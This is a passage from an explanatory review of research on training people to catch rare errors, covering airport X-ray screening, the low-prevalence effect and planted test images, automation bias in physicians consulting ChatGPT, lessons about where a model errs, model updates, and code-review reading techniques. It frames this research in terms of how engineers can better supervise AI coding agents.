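Training for engineers should therefore use the kinds of judgement they make at work rather than a generic attention game. But even the transfer Szalma found was from one simple display to another after a 15-minute break. Fraulini (2017), in *Examining Energetic and Structural Components of Knowledge of Result*, says that vigilance researchers have been concerned with transfer for decades, and that it is largely unknown how many forms of vigilance training work. There is also little evidence from real jobs. *The dangers of occupational vigilance*, a review of research on vigilance at work, concludes that vigilance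 in these settings remains poorly understood despite extensive laboratory research.

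## Airport baggage screening: learning what to look for and planted test images

Vigilance research mostly lacks evidence from real jobs, and baggage screening supplies some. It also resembles code review more than watching for a flashing zero does. Screeners look at one X-ray image after another and decide which bags need a closer check. Bombs and guns are extremely rare, and a bag that contains one can look much like any other. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that objects in these images lack their usual colours and show through one another where they overlap. Screeners also seldom learn what they missed, because a passenger who accidentally gets a knife through is unlikely to report it.

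Screeners can miss a threat because they do not know what it looks like on an X-ray, which trainers try to teach them with practice images. They can also miss one because they have stopped expecting threats, which airports try to prevent by adding fictional threats to the X-ray images of real bags.

### Learning to recognise threats

The best-studied training program is X-Ray Tutor. A screener has 15 seconds to inspect each image, clicks on any threat they see and rates their confidence. The program then shows whether the answer was right and makes any threat in the bag flicker. Threats first appear in easily recognised positions. As the screener improves, the program rotates them, covers them with other objects and puts them in more cluttered bags. It adjusts the difficulty separately for each screener and each threat. A 20-minute session covers 150 to 300 images.

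Two experiments at mid-size European airports compared X-Ray Tutor with conventional programs, which had fewer threat images and did not adapt to the trainee. The 209 screeners at one airport and 163 at the other trained for about 20 minutes a week. They took a test of 256 images, half of which contained a threat, before training and again after three and six months.

The groups started at the same level. After three months, or about four and a half hours of practice, the X-Ray Tutor groups scored about one standard deviation higher in sensitivity than the comparison groups at both airports. A typical member would have outscored about 85% of the comparison group. One of the conventional programs produced no measurable improvement and the other only a small one, so regular practice does not guarantee progress. The experiments can't show which feature of X-Ray Tutor made it more effective.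 Its users had also practised on the same interface as the test, which may have given them a small advantage.

Home-made bombs were the hardest threats to detect at first, but after six months the X-Ray Tutor groups detected them at least as well as guns. All the bombs had a detonator, wires, explosive, a trigger and a power source, so this result may not apply to other designs. Detection of knives improved least, perhaps because they are small and have few distinctive features.

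Half of the threats in the test were missing from X-Ray Tutor's library. Over the first three months, screeners improved about three-quarters as much on these as on the threats they had practised with. The researchers had matched each new threat in shape to a trained one, so this is strong evidence of transfer, but only to threats of similar shape. Smith and colleagues reported in 2005 that detection fell sharply when new images from the same categories replaced the trained ones. By analogy, an engineer who has practised finding boundary errors might find new ones but still overlook a missing permission check.

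#### Recognition or suspicion

Koller, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening*, compared 98 screeners who had trained with X-Ray Tutor for six months with 95 who had not. The trained screeners found more threats and raised fewer false alarms, so they had not simply become more suspicious. The researchers tested the two groups only after the training, so some of the difference could have existed beforehand. The experiments at the two airports, however, included a test at the start.

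Both groups had worked as screeners for about three years on average, so the untrained group's experience had evidently not taught them what the trained group learned from six months of short practice sessions. Similarly, programmers who often delegated to agents were no better at finding silent defects than those who delegated less often.

Koller and colleagues also split screeners' response times into time spent searching the image and time spent on everything else, such as recognising an item and deciding about it. Training affected the non-search time for every type of threat, but affected search time only for bombs and miscellaneous items. McCarley, Kramer and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, when they tracked people's eyes over five sessions of looking for knives. Sensitivity improved entirely because people got better at recognising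 a knife once they looked at it, and their scanning of the bag did not improve.

This skill seems specific to the material. In *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, professional screeners outperformed students on X-ray images but not on a search for letters. The same paper cites a study by Halbherr and colleagues of 5,717 screeners over four years, which found that performance rises most over the first 40 hours of training. At 20 minutes a week, 40 hours would take more than two years. However, the screeners did varying amounts of training, and those who did more may have been more motivated to begin with.

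Trainers can also teach what harmless items look like, which could help screeners spot threats that nobody has catalogued. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted item and could then search simulated baggage effectively by ruling out the items they knew. An engineer who knows a codebase's normal patterns may catch unfamiliar errors in a similar way, although these experiments tested only novices on simulated bags.

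### Why people miss rare threats

People who can recognise threats still miss more of them when threats are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner first measured this low-prevalence effect in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Much of the effect is a change in the response criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. In the standard version of signal detection theory, raising the criterion by 0.95 standard deviations raises misses from 7% to 30%, with no loss of sensitivity. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. The average shift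 was 1.8 standard deviations of the scores in the experiments, and sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller experiments tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average, but the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt.

Researchers who want to separate criterion from sensitivity here need to be careful with d'. Its formula assumes that the level of doubt varies equally among safe and dangerous bags. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains that in X-ray search it seems to vary more among dangerous ones, and finds support for a different measure:

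d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of doubt for safe bags divided by the spread for dangerous ones, a ratio of about 0.6 in several experiments. Suppose a screener finds 77% of threats and wrongly flags 10% of safe bags when threats are common, but finds 54% and flags 1% when they are rare. d<sub>a</sub> is about 1.8 in both cases, so only the criterion has moved. But d' rises from 2.0 to 2.4, which makes the screener look better when threats are rare, even though the share of threats missed doubles from 23% to 46%.

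Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses are only errors in responding. In their experiment, people who had got used to answering "nothing there" often knew they had just missed a target, and corrected themselves when given the chance. This probably explains some misses in fast laboratory tasks, but it does not explain the misses in later eye-tracking experiments where people never looked at the target.

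Experts doing their real jobs also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

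#### Feedback can make it worse

Feedback after every image made the criterion shift larger in the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "nothing there" was correct, which teaches people to keep giving that answer. The feedback effect was one of only two significant results among 24 tests of possible influences (p = 0.034), so it would be weak evidence by itself. But Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues in which novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. Rarity made both groups more reluctant to report a target when they received feedback, but not reliably when they didn't.

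In some laboratory vigilance tasks, feedback made people reluctant to respond, which suggests a similar risk here. An engineer who was told after every review whether the change was sound would mostly hear that it was, and might become more willing to approve the next one.

### Short bursts of frequent threats

In a 2007 paper, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one worked. It gave people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback.

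*Curing the Prevalence Effect in Visual Search* (2010), a conference abstract by Wolfe's team, shows why the feedback had to be arranged in this way. In their first attempt, people looking for guns and knives lowered their criterion during each burst but raised it again as soon as threats became rare. The researchers then gave full feedback during bursts of 40 images and none in between:

| Condition | Threats missed |
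|---|---|
| Rare threats, no bursts | 45% |
| Rare threats, with bursts and feedback | 21% |
| Frequent threats | 18% |

Caruso and colleagues think people used the bursts to estimate how common threats were, because nothing corrected that estimate afterwards. The method works by giving people a false impression of the risk, but the bursts also increased false alarms. At a checkpoint, each false alarm causes a delay while someone examines the bag.

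Newly trained US airport screeners also benefited from a burst of threats. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that they worked through five sets of images, with many threats in the fourth and few in the others. They detected more threats in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. There was no comparison group that saw few threats throughout, so some of the gain in the fifth set could have come from practice. That gain was also measured straight after the burst, so it is only weak evidence about performance on the next day's shift.

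#### Scattering the planted targets

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets work as well when spread through the task as when shown in a burst. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T was present in 10% of ordinary displays. Some students received a burst of 50 extra displays, half with a target, while others received 50 extra displays scattered through the task, all with a target. Both groups detected more of the ordinary targets than they did without the extra displays, and neither method was clearly better.

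In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O. When every planted target was a T, they found more Ts but no more Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at letters resembling the more frequently planted target and were less likely to overlook that target completely, which may explain the earlier result. Planting one kind of fault in an exercise might therefore improve detection of only that kind, as practice with missed alarms did for the AutoCAMS students.

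The planted targets helped even when students could not tell them apart from the other targets and received no feedback. With or without feedback, the average hit rate rose from 69% to 74%. Expecting more targets therefore seems to matter more than receiving feedback, although feedback may help with kinds of target that appear only occasionally.

False alarms barely changed, which Becker and colleagues see as a sign of higher sensitivity. But students almost never mistake an L for a T, so there were too few false alarms to calculate sensitivity. Cluttered bags are far more ambiguous, and the bursts did raise false alarms when people searched them. Planted cases may also add little where other safeguards exist. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

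### Planting threats in live work

For years, many airports have used a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the scans of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags as they pass through the machine. When a screener presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag. The system also records every fictional threat the screener misses.

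*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* says planted test images might improve detection by making threats more common and giving screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. Airports also use the results to judge staff. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

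#### As a measurement

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on the planted images had about 46% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would imply a detection rate of roughly 85%.

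The scores therefore measure something real, but they are imprecise for individuals. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for someone's job. Reaching that level took an average of 214 fictional threats per screener. The system at this airport added fictional threats to 2.9% of bags, so a screener had to inspect about 7,400 bags to see that many.

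#### As a way to improve detection

There is much less evidence that projection makes screeners better. Hit rates at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so screeners could have seen many of them repeatedly. Training, experience and staff selection may also have raised hit rates, and the study had no comparison group without projection.

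Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues which found that detection rose at airports that had adopted the system compared with those that had not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. This is encouraging, but airports that choose a new system may differ in other ways, such as having better management or more training. Much of the performance data is classified, which makes independent checks difficult.

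The data also do not show whether higher hit rates reflect better recognition or more suspicion. The system at the European airport recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and many of those contained a forbidden bottle of liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. Buser and colleagues therefore could not calculate a false-alarm rate. Some airports instead use stored images of complete bags, which lets them include bags known to be safe and count how often screeners flag them.

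The work added by extra inspections is easier to estimate. If 2.9% of bags show a fictional threat, a screener who finds every one has to inspect 29 bags in every thousand twice. False alarms could add more work. If projection made screeners wrongly flag three more safe bags in every hundred, staff would have to search about 30 extra bags per thousand by hand.

Planted threats also have to look real. Buser and colleagues cite a survey at one international airport in which screeners judged about a third of the images to be unrealistic. A screener who learns to spot the artificial edges of a projected gun can score well without getting better at finding guns. This may be one reason screeners at the European airport found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items in covert tests.

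Projection can even make screeners less careful. Someone who has only seen fictional threats may assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the system shows that it did not add a threat. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests as well, so that screeners expect threats that the system has not planted.

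## General AI courses compared with lessons on one system's errors

X-Ray Tutor taught screeners what particular threats look like. AI literacy courses are broader and cover what AI systems can do, where they tend to fail and why users should check their output. An employer that wants better supervision of agents could give its engineers such a course or teach the engineers where its own agent goes wrong. A general course stays useful when the company changes models, but engineers must still work out for themselves which parts of an agent's work to doubt.

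### Physicians who had taken an AI course

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional sources. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 randomly chosen physicians, and none in those for the other 22.

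Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. Under the trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), answers earned marks for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, and sensible next steps.

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six | Difference after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
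| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The averages understate how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy in the cases where it appeared, because the group shown errors also received sound advice on half of its cases. If that group did as well as the other on the three cases with sound advice, it named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

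The trial does not measure the course's effect, because every participant had taken it. The course helped only if untrained physicians would have lost more than the 14 points these participants lost from the same errors. Testing this would have required giving sound and flawed advice to both trained and untrained physicians and comparing the two groups' losses.

The study also had no group working without ChatGPT. The difference between the groups therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the group given bad advice may or may not have done worse than it would have without ChatGPT.

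The trial shows that people can spend 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output, and still be vulnerable to the models' errors. Students in Skitka's experiment also remained vulnerable after a lesson on automation bias. If chatbot errors are rarer at work than in the trial, physicians may miss an even larger share of them, just as people miss a larger share of threats in X-ray images when threats are rare.

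### Experience and general knowledge

Medical students showed a similar weakness in a pilot exercise. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports on 185 second-year students who attended a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, then ranked the possible diagnoses for one case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy rose overall, with 65 students improving, but 26 got worse.

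Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. A trainer who asks engineers how much they relied on an agent may therefore learn little about whether they relied on it wisely.

All the students attended the lecture, so the pilot, like the physicians' trial, had no untrained group for comparison. Some students might have improved just by thinking about the case a second time. The gains were largest among students who had started badly, but these students had the most room to improve, and some may have been unlucky with their first ranking.

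In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms far less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less than beginners, but still often. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with design limits, so it does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

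A technical background may not protect engineers from automation bias either. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) compared people at five levels of expertise in mathematics, logic and machine learning. People followed wrong recommendations even when they could usually do the task unaided, had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand that information.

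General lessons can still help some users. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, concluded that suitable tutorials "can help some people rely on ML models more appropriately". An earlier experiment by the same researchers, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) describe in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested a brief lesson on how a model's performance can vary between kinds of data. The lesson reduced over-reliance on the model when the data differed from its training data. Although the lesson was general, it told people when to be careful, which a blanket warning that AI makes mistakes does not do.

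### Appropriate reliance as two rates

The aim is to reduce over-reliance while keeping people willing to accept correct advice. Measuring appropriate reliance therefore requires two rates: the share of correct advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. When average trust falls, people often reject more wrong advice but also accept less correct advice.

Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and an engineer can take one of two courses. One gives a general warning about AI, and the other teaches where this agent tends to fail.

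| | Right advice accepted, of 80 | Wrong advice rejected, of 20 | All advice accepted, of 100 | Advice handled correctly, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72 | 6 | 86 | 78 |
| After the general warning | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| After lessons on the agent's errors | 68 | 18 | 70 | 86 |

After either course, the engineer accepts 70 recommendations instead of 86. A study that measured only average reliance would find no difference between the courses, although one improved the engineer's decisions and the other made them worse. Like the suspicion course in the earlier example, the warning could still be worthwhile if mistakes do serious harm.

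In signal detection terms, rejecting wrong advice is a hit and rejecting correct advice is a false alarm. However, rejecting wrong advice does not by itself produce the right answer. For example, an engineer who correctly doubts an agent's explanation of a bug still has to find the real cause.

Physicians can also rely on AI too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently got little benefit from a model that did the task well. A course that made them more suspicious of AI might have prevented a few errors, but it would not have addressed the larger gap between their scores and the model's.

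#### When a tutorial helps one group and harms another

How much someone should rely on a system also depends on how good they are at the task. In a study by He and colleagues, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the system too little.

The researchers gave some participants a tutorial that explained, after each wrong answer, why the correct answer was right and why theirs was not. This made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and performed significantly worse. He and colleagues suggest that this second group learned they were better than they had thought and wrongly concluded that they were better than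 the AI.

Across all participants, the improvement in appropriate reliance was not statistically significant. A course can help some trainees and harm others without changing the average much, so an employer testing one should look for both effects. Engineers who get feedback on their own skill should probably also be told how well the agent does on the same tasks.

#### When practice with errors only reduces reliance

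In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people practise finding a model's mistakes. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed there. They judged each review before and after seeing the model's answer, so the researchers could distinguish people who followed the answer from those who already agreed with it.

Some participants first worked through eight training reviews. For each one, the model gave a verdict and highlighted the words that had influenced it. Participants corrected the highlights and said whether the verdict was right, then received feedback on both. After this training, people relied on the model less but no more appropriately, although the researchers had expected them to learn when to trust it.

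People who saw the model's weaknesses early in the training underestimated its performance. This seems to conflict with the AutoCAMS experiments, in which one early failure made students check more carefully without lasting damage to their trust. But the AutoCAMS students then saw up to 20 correct diagnoses in a row, while the hotel-review training had only eight examples, designed to balance right and wrong verdicts. The AutoCAMS students could also look up evidence that settled whether a diagnosis was right. A hotel review offers only hints, so someone suspicious of the model can't reliably check it.

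### Teaching the patterns a model uses

Lessons about a particular model can cover how it reaches its answers or where those answers are wrong. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, taught the first, using the same kind of hotel reviews. Their model had learned, for example, that fake reviews of Chicago hotels often mention "Chicago", apparently because people who have never stayed at a hotel name the city instead of describing specific places.

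In the first of three experiments, 480 online workers either had no training or took one of five tutorials. One tutorial was a list of guidelines. Three others each showed ten example reviews, chosen at random or by one of two algorithms, with the important words highlighted. The fifth combined guidelines and examples. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help from the model.

After the tutorials, participants were only about 60% accurate on a task where guessing would give 50% and the model scored above 85%. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples were reliably better than no training, and examples chosen by the algorithms did no better than random ones. Participants rated the training far more highly than the results justified. About 74% called their tutorial useful, including 90% of those given the combined version, which was no more effective than the others.

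A second experiment kept the model's highlights on screen during the test, with colours showing whether each word suggested a real or a fake review. Accuracy rose to about 70%. In the third experiment, which also showed highlights during the test, people who had taken a tutorial did better than those who had not. The tutorial seems to have helped people use the model's cues, but it did not teach them to judge reviews well without the cues.

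These experiments provide little evidence about catching a model's errors, because the model happened to classify all ten tutorial examples correctly, so participants learned how it worked without seeing it fail. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorials did not establish proper trust in the model and recommend that future tutorials show its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

### Teaching where a model errs

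In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) built their training around the AI's weaknesses. Online workers could answer questions about short Wikipedia passages themselves or let a simulated AI answer for them. The passages covered 11 topics, such as music and football, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

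Fifty workers studied nine examples chosen to show where it succeeded and failed. For each example, they:

1. answered the question or handed it to the AI;
2. learned the correct answer and saw the AI's answer;
3. looked at two related examples and a list of words typical of the topic;
4. wrote down a rule about when to rely on the AI.

They then answered 15 more questions without feedback, with their own rules on screen. Another 50 workers had no such training but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the correct answer.

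| | Trained on nine examples | No training, but saw the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Score when answering themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Score when letting the AI answer | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55.2% | 48.9% |

The overall scores were almost identical, but trained workers did better on the questions they kept for themselves and worse on those they left to the AI. The AI alone scored 46.7, so the questions that trained workers handed over were hardly better suited to it than a random selection.

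The comparison put the trained workers at a disadvantage because only the untrained workers saw the AI's answers. Untrained workers who had already worked out an answer could see that the AI agreed and press its button to save typing, which would have raised their score for letting the AI answer. They could also spot some of its mistakes directly. The trained group kept up without seeing any answers, which suggests that the lessons taught them something.

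Only 25 of the 50 trained workers wrote accurate rules, for example that the AI was good at a particular topic. The others wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Learning the right lesson may have helped them, but people who can identify a pattern from nine examples may also be better at answering questions. Even workers with accurate rules often failed to follow them. A course for engineers should therefore check what trainees conclude from an example and whether they act on that conclusion.

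#### Choosing the lessons that people need

Because so many workers drew the wrong conclusions, the next version of the method gave them written rules. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used an algorithm that searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on a model too much or too little. A language model then describes each group and refines the description using cases it wrongly includes or leaves out.

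The algorithm chooses a group by how much a rule about it would help:

gain = errors people make with their present habits − errors they would make by following the rule

Suppose people usually ignore the model on 100 night-time motorway images and get 30 wrong, while the model gets 12 wrong. A rule to rely on the model for these images would reduce errors by 18. If the model is poor at another type of image but people already ignore it there, a rule to ignore it would not reduce errors. By the same logic, a course for engineers should concentrate on the errors they currently accept and the good work they needlessly redo, which a list of everything the agent does badly would not identify.

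Participants in the first test looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. Everyone received a card stating how accurate the model was overall and on several types of image. Some participants also practised on an example from each group of images, received feedback, and read the rule along with the success rates of people and the model. They then repeated the lessons they had got wrong. In the second test, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with advice from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

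| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with model, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons improved accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Trained participants also took 5.9 seconds per image, compared with 7.8 for the comparison group. The comparison group had seen the accuracy card too, so the figures on the card don't explain the gain.

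Practice with feedback, rather than the rules, may account for much of the benefit. A third group practised with feedback on examples chosen by another algorithm, but saw no descriptions or recommendations, and scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this was not reliably better than no lessons, and take this as a sign that familiarity with the task does not explain the main result. But given the spread of scores, 80.4% is also not reliably different from the 82.6% scored by the group taught the rules.

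The lessons had no effect on how well people answered the exam questions. People without the lessons already did slightly better than the model alone, which left less to gain from better decisions about when to use the model. Many participants also could not have answered the questions themselves. Learning that a model is weak at law, for example, does not help someone who knows no law to choose a better answer. Similarly, engineers who learn that an agent often makes concurrency errors still need to understand concurrency to find them.

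#### Telling people the error rate

A much simpler lesson tells people which kind of error a system tends to make. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 adults who looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed. An automated aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83% of images throughout. In one block of trials it rarely raised false alarms but missed more mines, while in another it missed fewer mines but raised more false alarms.

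| Setting of the aid | False alarms on images without a mine | Mines missed |
|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 12% | 22% |
| Many false alarms | 24% | 10% |

Before each block, half of the participants were told which setting the aid was using and what share of false alarms to expect. They trusted the aid more than the others did, and their threshold for reporting a mine stayed about the same in both blocks. Uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms, so its bias affected their judgements.

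However, the information did not improve sensitivity. Participants were right on 81% of images with one setting and 82% with the other, compared with 84% when they worked without the aid in a later block. People can use an overall error rate to decide how cautious to be, but not to work out which boxes contain a mine. Knocton and colleagues view the rise in trust as a benefit, and it may be one if people would otherwise ignore a useful aid, but it did not improve detection in this experiment.

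### Showing the warning during the work

Trainees may forget a lesson or fail to apply it, so some researchers put the information on the screen instead. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

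Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). All the participants had AI training, so the cues provided a benefit that their training alone had not. But the physicians could see the cues throughout, so the trial did not test whether they would check more carefully once the cues were removed.

The trial also cannot show which cue helped. The traffic light probably mattered more, because it pointed to particular recommendations. But it may have worked unusually well here because the other models had to recognise errors that researchers had planted. They might share more of the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make a physician less likely to question it. An engineer who asks a second agent to review the first agent's work takes the same risk.

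On-screen advice did not help in the experiments on traffic lights and exam questions, where some participants saw the rules as they worked, along with a recommendation to use or ignore the model. People who had taken the lessons did no better when they also saw this advice. On the exam questions, people who saw recommendations without having taken lessons scored 69.8%, compared with 75.0% for those with neither, and spent about six seconds longer on each question. The drop in score was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These recommendations described the model's performance on a whole group of questions, while the traffic-light signal shown to physicians rated each specific answer.

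### When the model changes

Gagan Bansal and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a model update can invalidate what users have learned to expect, even if the new model is better overall.

Suppose an agent writes 50 database queries and 50 functions that handle dates. An engineer who has learned that the queries are nearly always right checks only the date functions and catches 60% of the errors in them. Then a new model replaces the old one, and it is better at dates but worse at queries.

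| | Wrong queries, of 50 | Wrong date functions, of 50 | Total errors | Errors the engineer misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 15 | 16 | 7 |
| New model | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8.8 |

The new model makes over a third fewer errors, but the engineer misses more of them because the engineer still expects the old model's errors. A novice who checked a little of everything might do better.

Mozannar and colleagues (2021) also point out that a user's idea of when to rely on an AI has to change whenever the AI does. They assume that people judge a new case by similar ones they have seen, and fall back on old habits when they remember nothing similar. If so, seeing the new model handle dates well would teach the engineer nothing about its queries. Although this is only an assumption, it fits the AutoCAMS results, where practice with one kind of failure did not make people more careful about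 another. Mozannar and colleagues kept the AI the same throughout their experiment, so they did not measure how trained users cope with an update.

Models can change faster than researchers can test lessons about them. Qazi and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o in the summer of 2025 and had moved to ChatGPT-5.1 for the trial they reported in June 2026. An employer could keep a set of tasks with known answers, run each new model on them and teach engineers only what has changed. The algorithm from 2023 can write such lessons automatically, but it also needs records of how people use the model. In the traffic-light experiment, 25 people first had to do the task both with and without the model's help.

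Any retraining should probably begin with the tasks the old model did well. Engineers check that work least, so a new weakness there could go unnoticed the longest.

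## Teaching programmers to find faults in code they did not write

An engineer who knows that an agent often gets loops wrong still has to recognise a wrong loop when reading one. Researchers have tested ways of teaching this skill since the 1990s, when many companies held formal inspections in which several people searched a program or its specification for defects and then combined their lists. Most of the experiments taught a reading technique, a set of instructions for working through the program or specification.

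### Three ways to read the same function

The Python function below is supposed to add up a shop's sales from one day to another, including both days.

```
def total_sales(sales, first, last):
    total = 0
    for day in range(first, last):
        total = total + sales[day]
    return total
```

The function contains a boundary error. Python's `range(first, last)` stops just before `last`, so the function leaves out the final day. If the shop sold 10, 20 and 30 items on days 0, 1 and 2, the total for days 0 to 2 should be 60, but the function returns 30.

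A reviewer with no guidance reads code by habit, which researchers call ad hoc reading. They might remember how `range` works, or they might move on after seeing a tidy loop with sensible names.

A reviewer with a checklist answers a fixed list of questions. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, used a checklist of 27 questions, including whether array indices stay within bounds. In the faulty code they do, because the loop never runs past the end of the list, so a reviewer could answer correctly and still approve the code. A question about whether each loop covers exactly the right items would point to the error, but only if the person who wrote the checklist had thought to include it.

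Scenario-based reading gives the reviewer a procedure as well as questions. In one version, perspective-based reading, the reviewer takes the viewpoint of someone who will use the document. A reviewer reading as a tester would:

1. choose some inputs, such as sales of 10, 20 and 30 on days 0 to 2;
2. work out from the specification that the answer should be 60;
3. trace the code by hand and get 30.

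A reviewer reading as a code analyst would instead describe what the code does ("adds up sales until the day before the last") and compare that with the specification. In another version, defect-based reading, each reviewer looks for one class of fault. A reviewer following a scenario for boundary errors might look for every range in the specification, note whether it includes its end points, and check the code that handles it.

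Writing down the expected answer first might also have helped the five programmers in the coding experiment who saw incorrect output and accepted it.

### Scenarios for reading specifications

In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested defect-based reading on requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Each reader using this method had a scenario that covered one class of defect, involving inconsistent data types, safety properties, or ambiguous or missing information. Readers with scenarios found about 35% more defects than those who used a checklist or read ad hoc, according to a summary by Basili, Green and colleagues in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*. They were also no worse at finding defects outside their assigned class. The checklist was no better than ad hoc reading.

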